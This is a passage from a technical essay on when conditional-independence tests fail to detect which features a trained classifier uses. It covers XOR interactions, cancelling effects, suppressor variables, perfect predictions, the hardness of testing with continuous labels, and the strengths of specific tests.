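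*High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* (Lee, Krishnamoorthy and Piatkowski, 2026) extends the idea to larger groups. Suppose holding a set S fixed does not separate two variables in the graph. Then k-order faithfulness requires that there be a set of at most k other variables such that fixing them makes the two dependent, no matter which members of S one also fixes. Parity of m bits needs k = m − 1, because one has to fix all the other bits, so XOR needs k = 1 and parity of three bits needs k = 2.

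Lee and colleagues tested a search algorithm based on this assumption on small artificial problems. Each problem had three fair bits and an output that followed a given function 90 per cent of the time. The algorithm had to recover each variable's Markov blanket from 100 examples. The scores below are averages over ten repetitions, and a score of 1 means the algorithm found every member of the blanket and nothing else.

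| Function of three bits | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 0.025 | 0.050 | 1.000 |
| Exactly one bit is 1 | 0.283 | 0.675 | 1.000 |
| OR | 0.350 | 0.560 | 0.710 |
| AND | 0.410 | 0.618 | 0.618 |

The first row is what the theory predicts. The second row is more relevant in practice, because "exactly one bit is 1" does not violate faithfulness. The chance that the output is 1 is 0.5 when X1 is 0 and 0.3 when X1 is 1, a gap of 0.2, the same as for XOR with q = 0.6. With only 100 examples, testing one bit at a time often misses this gap, while fixing the other two bits makes the dependence much stronger. Testing features together can therefore help even when each has a detectable effect of its own.

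The price is a much larger search. For 100 candidate features, testing one of them with a single partner fixed takes 99 tests. Fixing every possible pair of partners takes 4,851, and every possible trio 156,849. At a threshold of 0.001, about five of the 4,851 tests would come out positive by chance even if the feature were unused. The worst-case running time of the algorithm grows in proportion to

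n^(k+1) × K^(k+l+1) × N,

where n is the number of variables, K is the largest size the candidate blanket reaches, N is the number of examples, and l is a limit on how many additional variables the algorithm holds fixed to check whether a dependence disappears. With n = 100 and K = 10, raising k by one multiplies this bound by 1,000.

Larger searches also need more data, because each additional fixed variable divides the examples into smaller groups. On standard benchmark networks with 5,000 examples, Lee and colleagues found that raising both k and l from 1 to 2 improved the score slightly on two networks whose variables have few values, from 0.78 to 0.82 and from 0.71 to 0.73. On two networks whose variables have many values, the score fell from 0.52 to 0.31 and from 0.62 to 0.44, which they attributed to tests with too few examples per group. Testing a suspected partner is therefore much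 easier than searching for one.

### Whether this happens in real networks

Reimers's reply, that such cases are uncommon in deep learning, relies on many of them being discrete.

The point about discreteness is weak, because the same problem can occur with continuous variables. Marx and colleagues give an example in which X and Z are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and the size of Y is random noise. Y is positive if X and Z have the same sign and negative otherwise. Whatever the value of X, Z is equally likely to be positive or negative, so Y is independent of X and, for the same reason, of Z. Marx and colleagues also mention a foreign-exchange dataset with strong three-way interactions. Besides, many of the features that people want to test are discrete, including two that Reimers tests in skin-lesion classifiers: the patient's sex and the presence of coloured patches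 in the picture.

Whether such cases are uncommon is an empirical question, and Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, provide some of the most direct evidence. They took one input at a time, masked random subsets of its words or image patches, and recorded the model's output. They then expressed the output as a sum of parity terms, with one coefficient for each set T of words:

F(T) = (1/2ⁿ) × Σ (−1)^|S∩T| × f(S)

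Here n is the number of words, S is the set of words left unmasked, f(S) is the resulting output, and the sum runs over all 2ⁿ sets S. F(T) is large if the output depends on whether the number of unmasked words from T is odd or even. XOR of two words gives a nonzero coefficient for the pair and zero for either word alone, whereas AND gives nonzero coefficients for the pair and for each word. If pure interactions were common, many sets would have large coefficients while their smaller subsets had none.

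Butler and colleagues found few features that matter only in combination in a film-review classifier and a model that matches images with captions. For each set of words or image patches with one of the k largest coefficients, they removed one member at a time and checked whether the smaller set's coefficient was also among the k largest. On average, more than 80 per cent of the smaller sets met this test. In nearly 100 per cent of cases, they could also start from a single word or patch and build up the whole set one member at a time, with every set along the way among the k largest.

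This is good evidence that large pure interactions are rare in these models, but both figures make the result look somewhat stronger than it is. On the first measure, a single word gets a perfect score as long as the constant term is on the list. If half the coefficients on the list belonged to single words, an overall average of 80 per cent would mean an average of only 60 per cent for the larger sets.

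The second measure can pass even when one of two words has no average effect. Suppose a model scores "good" at +1 and "not good" at −1, and gives 0 whenever "good" is masked. Averaged over whether the other word is masked, "not" lowers the score by 1, but "good" has no effect, because it raises the score by 1 when "not" is masked and lowers it by 1 when "not" is present. One can still build up the pair by starting from "not".

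Interactions in general are common. *SPEX* (2025), which describes an earlier version of the method, gives an example in which the most important three-way interaction was between exactly the three sentences that people had marked as needed to answer a question. *PolySAE* (2026) finds pairs of features inside language models whose joint meaning cannot be recovered from either one alone, such as "coffee" and "star", which together correspond to text about Starbucks. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) ranks pairs of internal features by how strongly they interact. But features that interact strongly can also have effects on their own. "Coffee" presumably affects what a language model predicts even when "star" is absent, so a test of "coffee" alone could detect that effect.

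Averaging an interaction over different contexts can hide an effect that measuring each context separately would show. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) sorts the interactions between two variables by how many other variables are present. For parity of three bits, with a bit counted as present when it is 1, the interaction between X1 and X2 is −2 when X3 is absent and +2 when X3 is present, so the average over both contexts is zero.

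There is also a reason to expect networks to learn few pure interactions among many features. Butler and colleagues cite theoretical work in which networks use lower-order terms as steps towards higher-order ones. Parity, the XOR of many bits, has no lower-order terms to serve as steps. If the parity depends on ten bits, a network that has learned to use nine of them predicts no better than one that uses none, so learning some of the bits does little to help training find the rest. This is much less of an obstacle with two bits, and small networks do learn XOR. Researchers have traced the circuits that compute it.

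Some everyday language tasks also have this structure. Suppose half the adjectives in a set of short reviews are positive, and "not" precedes 10 per cent of adjectives of either kind. A classifier that handles negation correctly calls half the reviews positive whether or not they contain "not", so its output is independent of the word's presence even though it uses the word. If the labels are correct except for random errors, the output is still independent of the word's presence when the label is held fixed. The adjective's effect is easy to detect because "not" is rare (q = 0.1).

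Arithmetic with months is another example. The month that comes six months after November depends on both the number added and the starting month. But if every starting month is equally likely, every correct answer is equally likely too, whatever the number added. Parity is the same kind of addition with two values instead of twelve. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that language models represent months as points on a circle, and that moving a model's internal state along the circle changes its answer predictably.

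For a task with three months, *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) splits a model's activations into contributions from single months, pairs of months, and all three together. The pair contributions depend strongly on the difference between the two months. But control experiments suggest that this pattern can arise simply because certain month names often occur together in text.

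Reimers's reply is therefore reasonable for a typical image classifier when the feature pushes the output mostly in one direction. It is much less convincing when another feature could reverse the effect, as the word "not" does, particularly if someone has balanced the data.

### XORs that a probe can read

Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, trained linear probes on the language model LLaMA-2-13B. A linear probe is a classifier that tries to predict a feature from a weighted sum of the network's internal activations. The probes could recover individual features of a text and also the XOR of two unrelated features. This was surprising because no weighted sum of two bits gives their XOR, so the network must have computed something more than the two features. The finding might seem to suggest that XORs are everywhere in language models.

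But that something may be a by-product. For two bits,

X1 XOR X2 = X1 + X2 − 2 × (X1 AND X2),

so a network whose activations contain both features and their AND also makes the XOR available to a probe, whether or not anything later in the network responds to it. Marks says that the XORs in the experiments seem "clearly not useful for anything". One reader suggested that they arise because the network computes each feature slightly differently when the other is present, and another tried to reproduce the effect in small networks with random weights.

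The effect may also be weaker in some models. A reader who tried a different model got over 90 per cent accuracy for the individual features but at most 75 per cent for their XOR. A probe that had found only the OR would also reach 75 per cent, since OR and XOR agree in three of the four rows of the truth table.

*Compressed Computation* (2025) offers an explanation based on a toy network. A probe can read both X1 and the XOR from this network, but the XOR needs weights about 2.4 times as large overall. Probe training usually penalises large weights, so a probe will tend to find X1 first.

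None of this shows that the model's output depends on an XOR. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can decode a feature the model does not rely on. It describes earlier work that used a probe to find the direction in which a network represents a feature, removed that direction from the activations, and measured how much the model's performance changed. Doing the same for the XOR direction would provide evidence about whether the model uses the XOR.

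## Effects that cancel out

An exclusive-or hides a feature because the feature's effect changes direction from one input to the next. A feature that has the same effect on every input can also be undetectable if another influence pushes the prediction the other way by the same amount. The opposing influence may come from a correlated feature, or from the feature itself through a second path.

### Two features that move together

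Suppose two features, X1 and X2, are jointly normal across the inputs of one class, such as photographs of melanomas. Each has mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The classifier's score is P = X1 − 2·X2.

Raising X1 by 1 and leaving X2 alone raises the score by 1 in every photograph. But photographs in which X1 is one unit higher also have an X2 that is half a unit higher on average, and this lowers the score by 1. The covariance is therefore zero:

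```
cov(X1, P) = var(X1) − 2·cov(X1, X2) = 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0
```

For jointly normal variables, zero covariance means independence, so the label-conditioned test cannot detect X1, however many photographs it uses. It easily detects X2, whose correlation with the score is −0.87. The test can detect X1 if it holds X2 fixed along with the label, because the score then rises and falls exactly with X1.

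Effects that almost cancel take a lot of data to detect, as they did with XOR. The last column below gives the number of inputs from one class that a correlation test needs to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting X1 at a significance threshold of 0.05.

| Correlation of X1 and X2 | Correlation of X1 and P | Inputs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | about 40 |
| 0.4 | 0.11 | about 670 |
| 0.45 | 0.06 | about 2,500 |
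| 0.49 | 0.01 | about 60,000 |
| 0.5 | 0 | no number is enough |

Full independence depends on the variables being normally distributed. Suppose instead that X1 and X2 are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, again with correlation 0.5. When X1 is 1, the score is −1 three times out of four and 3 otherwise. When X1 is −1, the score is 1 three times out of four and −3 otherwise. The average score is 0 in both cases, so partial correlation would miss X1, but the scores are distributed differently, and a test for non-linear relations would detect this.

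The causal graph behind the label-conditioned test rules this example out, because it requires the remaining features to be independent of X1 given the label. If the score is a weighted sum of the features, this independence makes X1's covariance with the score, given the label, equal to its weight times its variance, so the other features cannot cancel its effect. In photographs, however, features such as size, colour and position are often correlated within a class, which violates the assumption.

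### One feature with two routes

Now imagine a risk score computed from a patient's record. X is age and M is blood pressure, in units chosen so that blood pressure rises by 2 on average for each unit of age. The score is blood pressure minus what is normal for the patient's age:

```
M = 2X + U_M
P = M − 2X = U_M
```

Age raises the score by 2 through blood pressure and lowers it by 2 directly, so its total effect is zero. The score then depends only on U_M, the part of blood pressure unrelated to age, so it is independent of age.

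In the melanoma example, changing X1 was enough to reveal its effect, because X1 does not cause X2 and so X2 did not change. Age, however, affects blood pressure. If we could make the patients one unit older and let their blood pressure respond, the two effects would cancel out and their scores would stay the same on average. To see the effect of age alone, we have to change the age in the record while keeping the blood pressure reading fixed.

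| | Correlated features (X1) | Two routes (age) |
|---|---|---|
| Observe the feature and the score | no dependence | no dependence |
| Change the feature, let the rest respond | score rises by 1 | no change |
| Change the feature, hold the rest fixed | score rises by 1 | score falls by 2 |

The score uses age in the sense defined at the start, since two records that differ only in age get different scores. Yet the total effect of age on the score is zero. *When Dependence Disappears* repeats a well-known medical example with the same structure. Birth control pills raise the risk of thrombosis, but they also prevent pregnancy, which also raises that risk.

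This case is especially awkward for people who infer causal graphs from data because, as Weinberger (2017) explains in *Faithfulness, Coordination and Causal Coincidences*, a wrong graph, X → M ← P, fits the data perfectly. They therefore can't tell from the data that faithfulness has failed. With a trained model we can rule this graph out, because the score cannot change the patient's blood pressure. If age and the score are dependent once blood pressure is fixed, there must be an arrow from age to the score.

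*Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues, 2013) makes the same point more generally. If we know the causal order of the variables, we can test each arrow without assuming faithfulness by holding the other causes fixed. This requires measuring those other causes, which is easy with a medical record of ten entries but not with a photograph.

### The probability-zero defence

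The standard defence of faithfulness, as with XOR, is that an exact balance has probability zero. If a is the effect of X on M, b is the effect of M on P, and c is the direct effect of X on P, the routes cancel only if ab = −c. The combinations that cancel form a surface in the three-dimensional space of possible values, and a surface has no volume. If a, b and c come from a continuous distribution, the probability of landing on that surface is therefore zero. Weinberger compares this to hitting a particular line on a board with an infinitely thin dart. Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines proved the result for linear models, and Christopher Meek gave a similar proof for discrete variables.

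The argument doesn't require the coefficients to be completely random. Weinberger cites a result by the philosopher Daniel Steel that the argument holds as long as each coefficient still varies continuously once the others are known. But, as with XOR, the argument applies only to exact cancellation.

### How common near-cancellation is

For finite samples, researchers use a stricter assumption called strong faithfulness. It requires variables that the graph connects to be not just dependent but correlated more strongly than some threshold λ, whatever other variables are held fixed (unless fixing them blocks every path). The threshold should be roughly 1/√n for a sample of n examples, since smaller correlations are hard to distinguish from sampling error.

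Uhler and colleagues asked how often linear models with normal noise satisfy strong faithfulness. The coefficient values that produce a given cancellation form a surface in the space of coefficients. With three variables and all three arrows present, there are six such surfaces, three flat and three curved. Each surface has zero volume, but strong faithfulness also excludes the region close to it, which does have volume. The number of surfaces grows quickly with the number of variables.

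Most models did not meet the condition in simulations with ten variables, each directly linked to two others on average, and coefficients drawn uniformly between −1 and 1.

| Threshold λ | Rough sample size (1/λ²) | Share of models that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | nearly all |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | about 90 per cent |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | about 70 per cent |

Some of these failures come from a single weak arrow rather than from cancellation. Uhler and colleagues proved lower bounds on the failure rate that help distinguish the two causes. In a tree, only one path joins any two variables, so nothing can cancel. With ten variables and λ = 0.01, the lower bound is 9 per cent for a tree and 37 per cent for a single ring, where two paths join every pair. Excluding small coefficients greatly reduced the failures in trees but made hardly any difference in graphs with many parallel paths between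 two variables, because large effects can cancel too.

These figures show a serious problem for recovering a whole graph, but they overstate the risk to a test of one feature. A model counts as a failure if any pair of variables is nearly independent given any set of the others. Ten variables offer up to 11,520 combinations of pair and set, while a feature-use test depends on only one. In the three-variable model of Uhler and colleagues, with coefficients drawn in the same way, the correlation between X and P is below 0.1 in about 11 per cent of cases and below 0.01 in about 1 per cent. Without the route through M, the first figure would be 10 per cent, so most of these low correlations come from weak effects rather than cancellation.

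Non-linear models give similar results. In *Since Faithfulness Fails*, Olko, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) generated data in which each variable was the output of a small, randomly initialised neural network plus noise. With six variables and an average of one neighbour each, about half of the models were strongly faithful at λ = 0.03, and 20 per cent were at λ = 0.1.

They also checked whether this matters in practice, using 90 datasets with five variables and a method that scored every possible graph. The datasets that needed only 20 examples had a λ of about 0.2, while those that needed 8,000 all had a λ below 0.05. The method recovered 34 of the 90 graphs with 2,500 examples and 35 with 8,000.

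Olko and colleagues measured dependence with a rank correlation, which is near zero both when effects cancel and when the relation is XOR-like, so their figures include both cases. They note that real data may behave differently from the output of random networks. Trained networks also differ from random ones, so cancellation could be either rarer or more common in them.

Some methods for inferring graphs avoid the problem by making other assumptions, for instance about the form of the equations or the noise. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (Yi, He et al., 2025) lists ten of the twelve methods it compares as suitable for unfaithful data. One of the two exceptions is PC, which relies on conditional independence, as does the label-conditioned test.

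### Cancellation by design

The probability-zero argument also requires that nothing steers the coefficients towards cancellation. Andersen (2013) argues in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters* that this is often false. A number drawn at random from a continuous range is almost certain to be irrational, yet we meet rational numbers all the time because we do not get them that way. Similarly, biologists tend to study organisms that have survived, and many of these survive because their internal processes balance.

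Andersen's main example is sea slugs that live in estuaries, where salinity varies with the tides and seasons. External salinity affects the slugs' cells in several ways, and two ion pumps together keep the cells in balance. Across the range of conditions in which the slugs live, internal and external salinity are independent even though they are causally connected. Slugs with less well-matched pumps left fewer offspring, so selection favoured the values that violate faithfulness. Parts of a neural network can also compensate for one another, which complicates experiments that disable one of them.

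People can also make effects cancel out on purpose. In one of Steel's examples, a city improves its roads, expects faster driving and more deaths, and hires just enough police to keep deaths from rising. Road improvement then has no overall effect on deaths, although it affects deaths directly and through speeding.

Weinberger replies that such examples leave out a variable. The city's decision depends on how dangerous the roads are, so the number of police and the number of deaths have a common cause. If we add the decision to the model, with hiring nobody as an option, road improvement and deaths are dependent again. With the slugs, the missing variable is survival. Both pumps affect it, so it is a collider, and biologists hold it fixed by studying only living slugs. Among all the slugs that hatched, the effects would not cancel on average.

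The remaining cancellations are coincidental. Weinberger argues that we should prefer a causal model that predicts an independence to one that needs finely balanced numbers to accommodate it. He does not claim that coincidental cancellations are improbable. Two coins that each land heads 90 per cent of the time will usually both land heads, even though neither influences the other. His rule is sensible for choosing between theories, but it cannot show that a particular network ignores a particular feature.

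In *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference* (2023), Weinberger argues that self-regulating systems are not cases of two cancelling routes. A Watt governor keeps a steam engine at a steady speed by closing the steam valve as the engine speeds up. A brief change in the load affects the speed only for a moment, because the feedback corrects any deviation. The speed's lasting independence from the load arises "by design" and does not require coefficients to match exactly, so the argument that exact cancellation has probability zero does not apply.

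*When Dependence Disappears* describes how variables can also become nearly independent when an effect changes sign over time. In its simplified example, predators affect the growth of their prey in opposite directions in two phases of an ecological cycle. This is XOR again, with the phase as the second bit, so the average effect disappears only if the phases are equally long. The article's claim that this near-independence needs no fine-tuning is therefore only partly right.

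### Whether training is a tuner

An image classifier that computes its output in a single pass has no feedback loop when it makes a prediction. There is feedback during training, which repeatedly measures the network's prediction errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them, but it is not obvious that reducing these errors should make effects cancel out.

In at least one standard setting, it does. Suppose the features in two classes are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ, and the class means differ by a vector d. The most accurate classifier is a weighted sum of the features, and its weights w satisfy

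```
w = Σ⁻¹ d
```

With the label held fixed, the covariances between the features and the score are the entries of Σw, which equals d. So each feature's covariance with the score is the difference in that feature's mean between the two classes, whatever its weight. If a feature has the same mean in both classes, the label-conditioned test cannot detect it, even when its weight is large.

The score X1 − 2·X2 is an example. Suppose X1 has the same mean in melanomas and harmless lesions, X2 is lower by 1.5 in melanomas, and the variances and correlation are as before. The formula then gives weights of 1 and −2. X1 alone carries no information about the diagnosis, but it helps to predict the part of X2 that is unrelated to the disease, which the classifier subtracts. If the classes are equally common, adding X1 raises the accuracy from 77 to 81 per cent. Statisticians call a feature like X1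 a suppressor variable.

Training on a finite sample would produce slightly different weights, leaving a small correlation between X1 and the score. The researcher usually couldn't detect this correlation without testing the classifier on more examples than it was trained on.

The risk score that corrects blood pressure for age works in the same way, and so would a network that judged the darkness of a lesion against the surrounding skin. Correcting for a nuisance variable helps prediction, so training does not set the coefficients at random, and the argument that exact cancellation has probability zero does not protect a test of such a feature. This does not show how often deep networks come close to exact cancellation. Real features are rarely normal with equal covariances, and a non-linear test may detect a dependence that a correlation misses.

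Weinberger's reply to the policymaker example does not solve the problem for a test of one trained network, because such a test holds the weights fixed. The missing common cause would be the training data, which determine both weights. Networks trained on other data would have other weights, and across many such networks the effects would not cancel.

His advice to study the same variables in several populations is more useful, because the weights stay the same when the data change. If the correlation between X1 and X2 were 0.2 in another hospital's photographs, the covariance between X1 and the score would be 0.6, and about 90 photographs of one class would be enough to detect it.

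### Training a network to pass the test

Some methods come closer to tuning for cancellation directly. Adversarial debiasing tries to stop a network from using an unwanted variable, such as the patient's age, by adding a second loss that penalises statistical dependence on that variable. Earlier methods penalised any dependence, so they would penalise even the border-only classifier described above.

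Reimers instead penalises only the dependence that remains when the true label is fixed, which trains the network to pass the label-conditioned test. The thesis proves that, under certain assumptions about how the bias arises, the best possible classifier meets this condition but not the older one. *Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Conditional Adversarial Debiasing (2021)* reports that the new loss gives higher accuracy on unbiased test sets, in experiments that include photographs of cats and dogs.

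This improves on penalising all dependence, but a network can meet the condition and still use the variable. Suppose X1 is the unwanted variable in the melanoma example. The classifier X1 − 2·X2 meets the condition exactly, even though it uses X1. A classifier that ignores X1 and outputs −2·X2 has a covariance of −1 with X1 within each class, so the second loss would penalise it but not the classifier that uses X1. This is inferred from the arithmetic rather than observed in networks trained with the method, and the example still violates the test's assumption about the remaining features.

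Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. Reimers writes of climate data that omitting a variable is not enough when others depend on it, and that "we must actively correct other variables". Subtracting the influence of X1 from X2 is one such correction. It may satisfy someone who wants decisions that do not vary with age among patients with the same diagnosis, but it should not satisfy someone who has promised that the classifier does not take age into account.

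Accuracy on an unbiased test set is only a weak check. If X1 and X2 were uncorrelated in the test set, the classifier that uses X1 would be right 75 per cent of the time and the one that ignores it 77 per cent. Changing X1 while holding X2 fixed is a more direct check, because it would change the first classifier's score but not the second's.

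## Constant outputs, perfect predictions and small samples

Reimers and colleagues' 2019 warning includes "a trivial function" alongside the XOR gate and effects that cancel out. They don't say which functions they mean, but the simplest is a constant. If a classifier gives every photograph a score of 0.5, its output is independent of every feature, whatever other variables one holds fixed.

Whether the test gets this case wrong depends on how one draws the graph. The 2019 paper draws an arrow from X to P if the equation for P takes X as an input. Under that rule, P = 0.5 + 0 × X has an arrow from X to P but no dependence between them, so faithfulness fails. But changing X never changes this output, so X is not a used feature as defined at the start, and the test's result of "not used" is correct.

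Concluding that a network doesn't use a feature can be wrong when the output is constant only on the data at hand. Suppose a classifier flags every lesion more than 30 mm wide and no others, and the widest lesion in the test collection measures 20 mm. The classifier uses width, but no test on those photographs can detect this because the classifier returns the same answer for all of them.

### Predictions that are always right

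Now suppose that a classifier's prediction always equals the true label. The prediction varies over the whole collection, but not among inputs with the same label. Once we know L, we know P, and the feature X can't tell us anything more about it:

```
Pr(X, P | L) = Pr(X | L) × Pr(P | X, L)
             = Pr(X | L) × Pr(P | L)
```

This is the definition of conditional independence, and it holds for every X, so by the label-conditioned test, a perfect classifier uses no features.

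For example, suppose artificial lesions have a border score between 0 and 1 and are labeled melanoma if the score is above 0.5. A network learns this rule exactly. Among the melanomas, the border score varies from 0.5 to 1, but the network flags all of them, so the test finds no dependence between the score and the output. Yet the border score is the only feature the network uses, and raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 changes the output.

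The oracle in the experiment with 8 by 8 fields of numbers was such a case, since it returned the true α without using the field. Its p-values were 0.059 for the mean and 0.073 for the standard deviation, both above the threshold of 0.01. Reimers and colleagues correctly concluded that the oracle used neither feature.

But the test receives only the feature, the label and the prediction for each field. A network that computed the label exactly from the field would produce the same three columns as the oracle, and so the same p-values. No network could recover α exactly from 64 noisy numbers. But if the label had been the standard deviation of the field itself, the estimator that computes the standard deviation would have had zero error, and the test could not have distinguished it from an oracle.

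The same fact weakens the proof in Reimers's thesis that the best possible classifier passes the label-conditioned test for an unwanted variable. In that proof, the label and the best classifier's output both equal the same multiple of an underlying signal, so the classifier is perfect. A perfect classifier passes the test for every variable, including those it uses.

So the test can detect the use of a feature only if both the feature and the prediction vary among inputs with the same label. In the example of red circles and green squares, inputs with the same label all have the same colour, so the test can't detect the use of colour even in a classifier that uses only colour.

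### Decisions, saturated scores and raw scores

Few classifiers are perfect, but a good one can be close enough to cause problems, especially if the researcher tests its decisions rather than its scores. Among patients with melanoma, an accurate classifier's decisions differ only where it makes a mistake, so the test checks whether the feature predicts those mistakes.

Suppose a classifier misses 10 of 1,000 melanomas, half the patients are young, and all 10 misses are in young patients. This is the most lopsided result possible, but its p-value is about 0.002, which is significant at a threshold of 0.01 but not at the threshold of 0.001 that Reimers and colleagues used for everyday photographs.

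The network in the boxes and crosses example classified every test image correctly, so a test of its decisions would have found no dependence on any of the seven patterns. The researchers could detect dependence only because they tested the network's numerical output instead.

Scores can also lose their variation when they are saturated, meaning so close to 1 that they round to it. Many classifiers turn a raw score z into a probability with the function 1/(1 + e^−z), so raw scores of 8 and 12 become 0.9997 and 0.99999. A file that keeps three decimal places records both as 1.000. In the 32-bit arithmetic common in deep learning, the probability for any raw score above about 17 rounds to exactly 1.

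Testing the raw score avoids this problem, but it also changes the question. A feature can move the raw score from 8 to 9 without changing the diagnosis. A researcher who reports that a classifier uses a feature should therefore say which output the claim is about.

Shrinking variation also complicates studies of how networks learn. *Investigating Neural Network Training on a Feature Level using Conditional Independence* (Penzel, Reimers and colleagues, 2022) applied the label-conditioned test repeatedly while a small network learned to tell handwritten threes from eights. The 20 features were each image's distances from prototype images of ten digits and ten kinds of clothing. As accuracy rose, the number of features the test identified as used fell by more than half. Penzel and colleagues interpret this as the network concentrating on useful information. They may be right, but a more accurate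 network's outputs also vary less within each label, so the test could identify fewer features even if the network used as many as before.

### When fixed variables determine the feature

Faithfulness often fails when some variables are exact functions of others, as in perfect prediction, because fixing one variable can then fix another that could still vary according to the graph.

Suppose a classifier responds to the area of the rectangle around a lesion. If we hold the rectangle's height and width fixed, the area can't vary, so area and prediction are independent despite the arrow between them. Around 1990, Dan Geiger, Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl extended d-separation to cover such cases. Their rule treats a variable as fixed if it is an exact function of its direct causes and all of those are fixed.

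This limits the remedy for XOR and for cancelling effects, which is to hold more features fixed. Doing so may also remove the variation in X, as it does when an XOR label has no noise.

Applying the extended rule would not have revealed the problem with the perfect classifier. Fixing the label "melanoma" does not fix the photograph, so the graph does not imply that the prediction must be constant. The prediction is constant because training has made the network's function agree with the label.

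### What no test can do with a continuous label

The failures above would occur even with unlimited data. Finite samples cause more, and the most fundamental of these involves labels that vary continuously, such as α in the 8 by 8 fields or temperature in a climate model.

Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that no test of conditional independence works for all continuous variables. If a test has a false-positive rate of at most 5 per cent for every continuous distribution in which X and P are independent given L, then it also has at most a 5 per cent chance of detecting any real dependence, whatever the sample size. A test that ignored the data and concluded at random, 5 per cent of the time, that the network uses the feature would do as well.

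An example from He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, shows why. Let C be a normally distributed number and D its thirtieth decimal digit. Let A and B each be D plus independent standard normal noise. A and B have a correlation of about 0.89, but they are independent once C is fixed, because C determines D. Someone who recorded C to only ten decimal places could not discover this, because C would seem unrelated to the correlation.

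The proof by Shah and Peters uses the same trick. For any distribution in which X and P are dependent given L, they construct another in which the far digits of L encode X. Fixing L then fixes X, up to a little noise, and makes X and P independent. Samples from the two distributions look almost exactly the same, so a test that detects the dependence in the first must give a false positive in the second.

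The theorem requires a continuous conditioning variable. If the label has only a few values, such as melanoma and harmless lesion, researchers can test for ordinary independence within each class and combine the results. To find the p-value, they repeatedly shuffle the feature values among inputs with the same label and count how often the dependence in the shuffled data is at least as strong as in the real data. This controls false positives at any sample size. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the label-conditioned test for lesions, birds and everyday objects, unless researchers also condition on a continuous feature to uncover an XOR or a cancellation.

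With a continuous conditioning variable, one has to assume that similar values of it go with similar distributions of X and P. This excludes cases where X or P depends on the variable's thirtieth decimal place. In *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, Chen, Hore and Barber (2026) study tests that group inputs with similar values and shuffle only within each group. Smaller groups make the assumption safer, and Chen and colleagues prove that under suitable smoothness conditions, even groups of two reduce the test's power (its chance of detecting a dependence that exists) by only a constant factor.

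A simple version of such a test sorts the 10,000 fields by α and pairs neighbours, so that the two values of α in a pair differ by about 0.0001 on average. It then checks whether the field with the larger standard deviation in each pair also has the larger prediction. This should happen in about half of the 5,000 pairs if the estimator ignores the standard deviation. With the estimator that returns the standard deviation, it would happen in every pair, and the p-value would be practically zero. The test used in 2019 gave this estimator a p-value of 0.0014, so most of the weakness in that experiment came from the choice of test.

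Holding many features fixed makes close neighbours harder to find. An alternative is to predict X and P separately from the variables held fixed, then test whether the two sets of prediction errors, called residuals, are dependent. He et al. examined why such tests often give false positives in practice. If both predictions are too low in the same region, both residuals are too high there, which makes them look dependent.

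In one simulation, the false positive rate was 0.21 when the two predictions relied on the same part of the conditioning variable as the dependence being tested, and 0.10 when they relied on a different part. The usual target is 0.05. Collecting more test data raises the false positive rate if the predictions don't also improve, because a larger sample makes it easier to detect the errors the two predictions share.

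### How the tests measure dependence

The choice of statistical test also determines which kinds of dependence a researcher can find.

**Partial correlation** is the simplest method. With class labels, it subtracts the class average from each feature value and from each score, then correlates the residuals. It is fast but misses relations with no linear part.

It can also give false positives. Shah and Peters describe a case in which X = Z × N₁ and Y = Z × N₂, where Z, N₁ and N₂ are independent standard normal variables. X and Y are independent given Z, but both tend to be far from zero when Z is. This triples the variance of the usual test statistic, so a test with a threshold of 0.05 would give a false positive about 26 per cent of the time. Class labels can cause a similar problem if both the feature and the score vary much more in one class than in the other. Shuffling within each class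 avoids this problem.

Reimers and colleagues used **FCIT**, the fast conditional independence test, for the 8 by 8 fields. It trains one decision tree to predict a variable from the label alone and another to predict it from the label and the feature, then compares their errors. Reimers points out that this comparison can miss a dependence. If Y is uniform between −1 and 1 and X = Y², then X determines the size of Y but not its sign. The best guess for Y is zero with or without X, so the second tree does no better than the first. FCIT would therefore miss a feature that makes scores more extreme in both directions.

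**cHSIC**, the conditional Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, compares inputs in pairs. It measures how similar the two feature values are and how similar the two predictions are, and checks whether these similarities go together more than the labels can explain. The similarity of two values a distance d apart is

exp(−d² / 2σ²),

so it falls from 1 towards 0 as they move apart. The width σ decides what counts as close, and researchers often set it to the median distance between values. In principle, cHSIC can detect any form of dependence. In practice, a σ that is too large blurs fine patterns, and one that is too small picks up noise. The number of pairs also grows with the square of the sample size, which makes the test slow.

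**RCoT**, the randomised conditional correlation test, is a faster approximation to a related kernel test. It passes the feature and the prediction through a few sine-like waves with random frequencies, removes what the label explains, and checks whether what remains is correlated. Penzel and colleagues used five waves each for the feature and the prediction, and 25 for the label. RCoT can handle large datasets, but it may miss a pattern that none of the random waves follows closely.

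**CMIknn** estimates conditional mutual information, which is the amount of information that X and P carry about each other once L is known. In terms of entropy H, a measure of uncertainty,

I(X; P | L) = H(X, L) + H(P, L) − H(L) − H(X, P, L).

This is zero only if X and P are conditionally independent. The test estimates it from the distances between each input and its nearest neighbours, then computes a p-value by exchanging feature values between inputs with similar labels. Penzel and colleagues set the size of the neighbourhood to a tenth of the sample, or 100 inputs out of 1,000. Dependence on a much finer scale would be hard to detect.

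### Why averaging hides interactions

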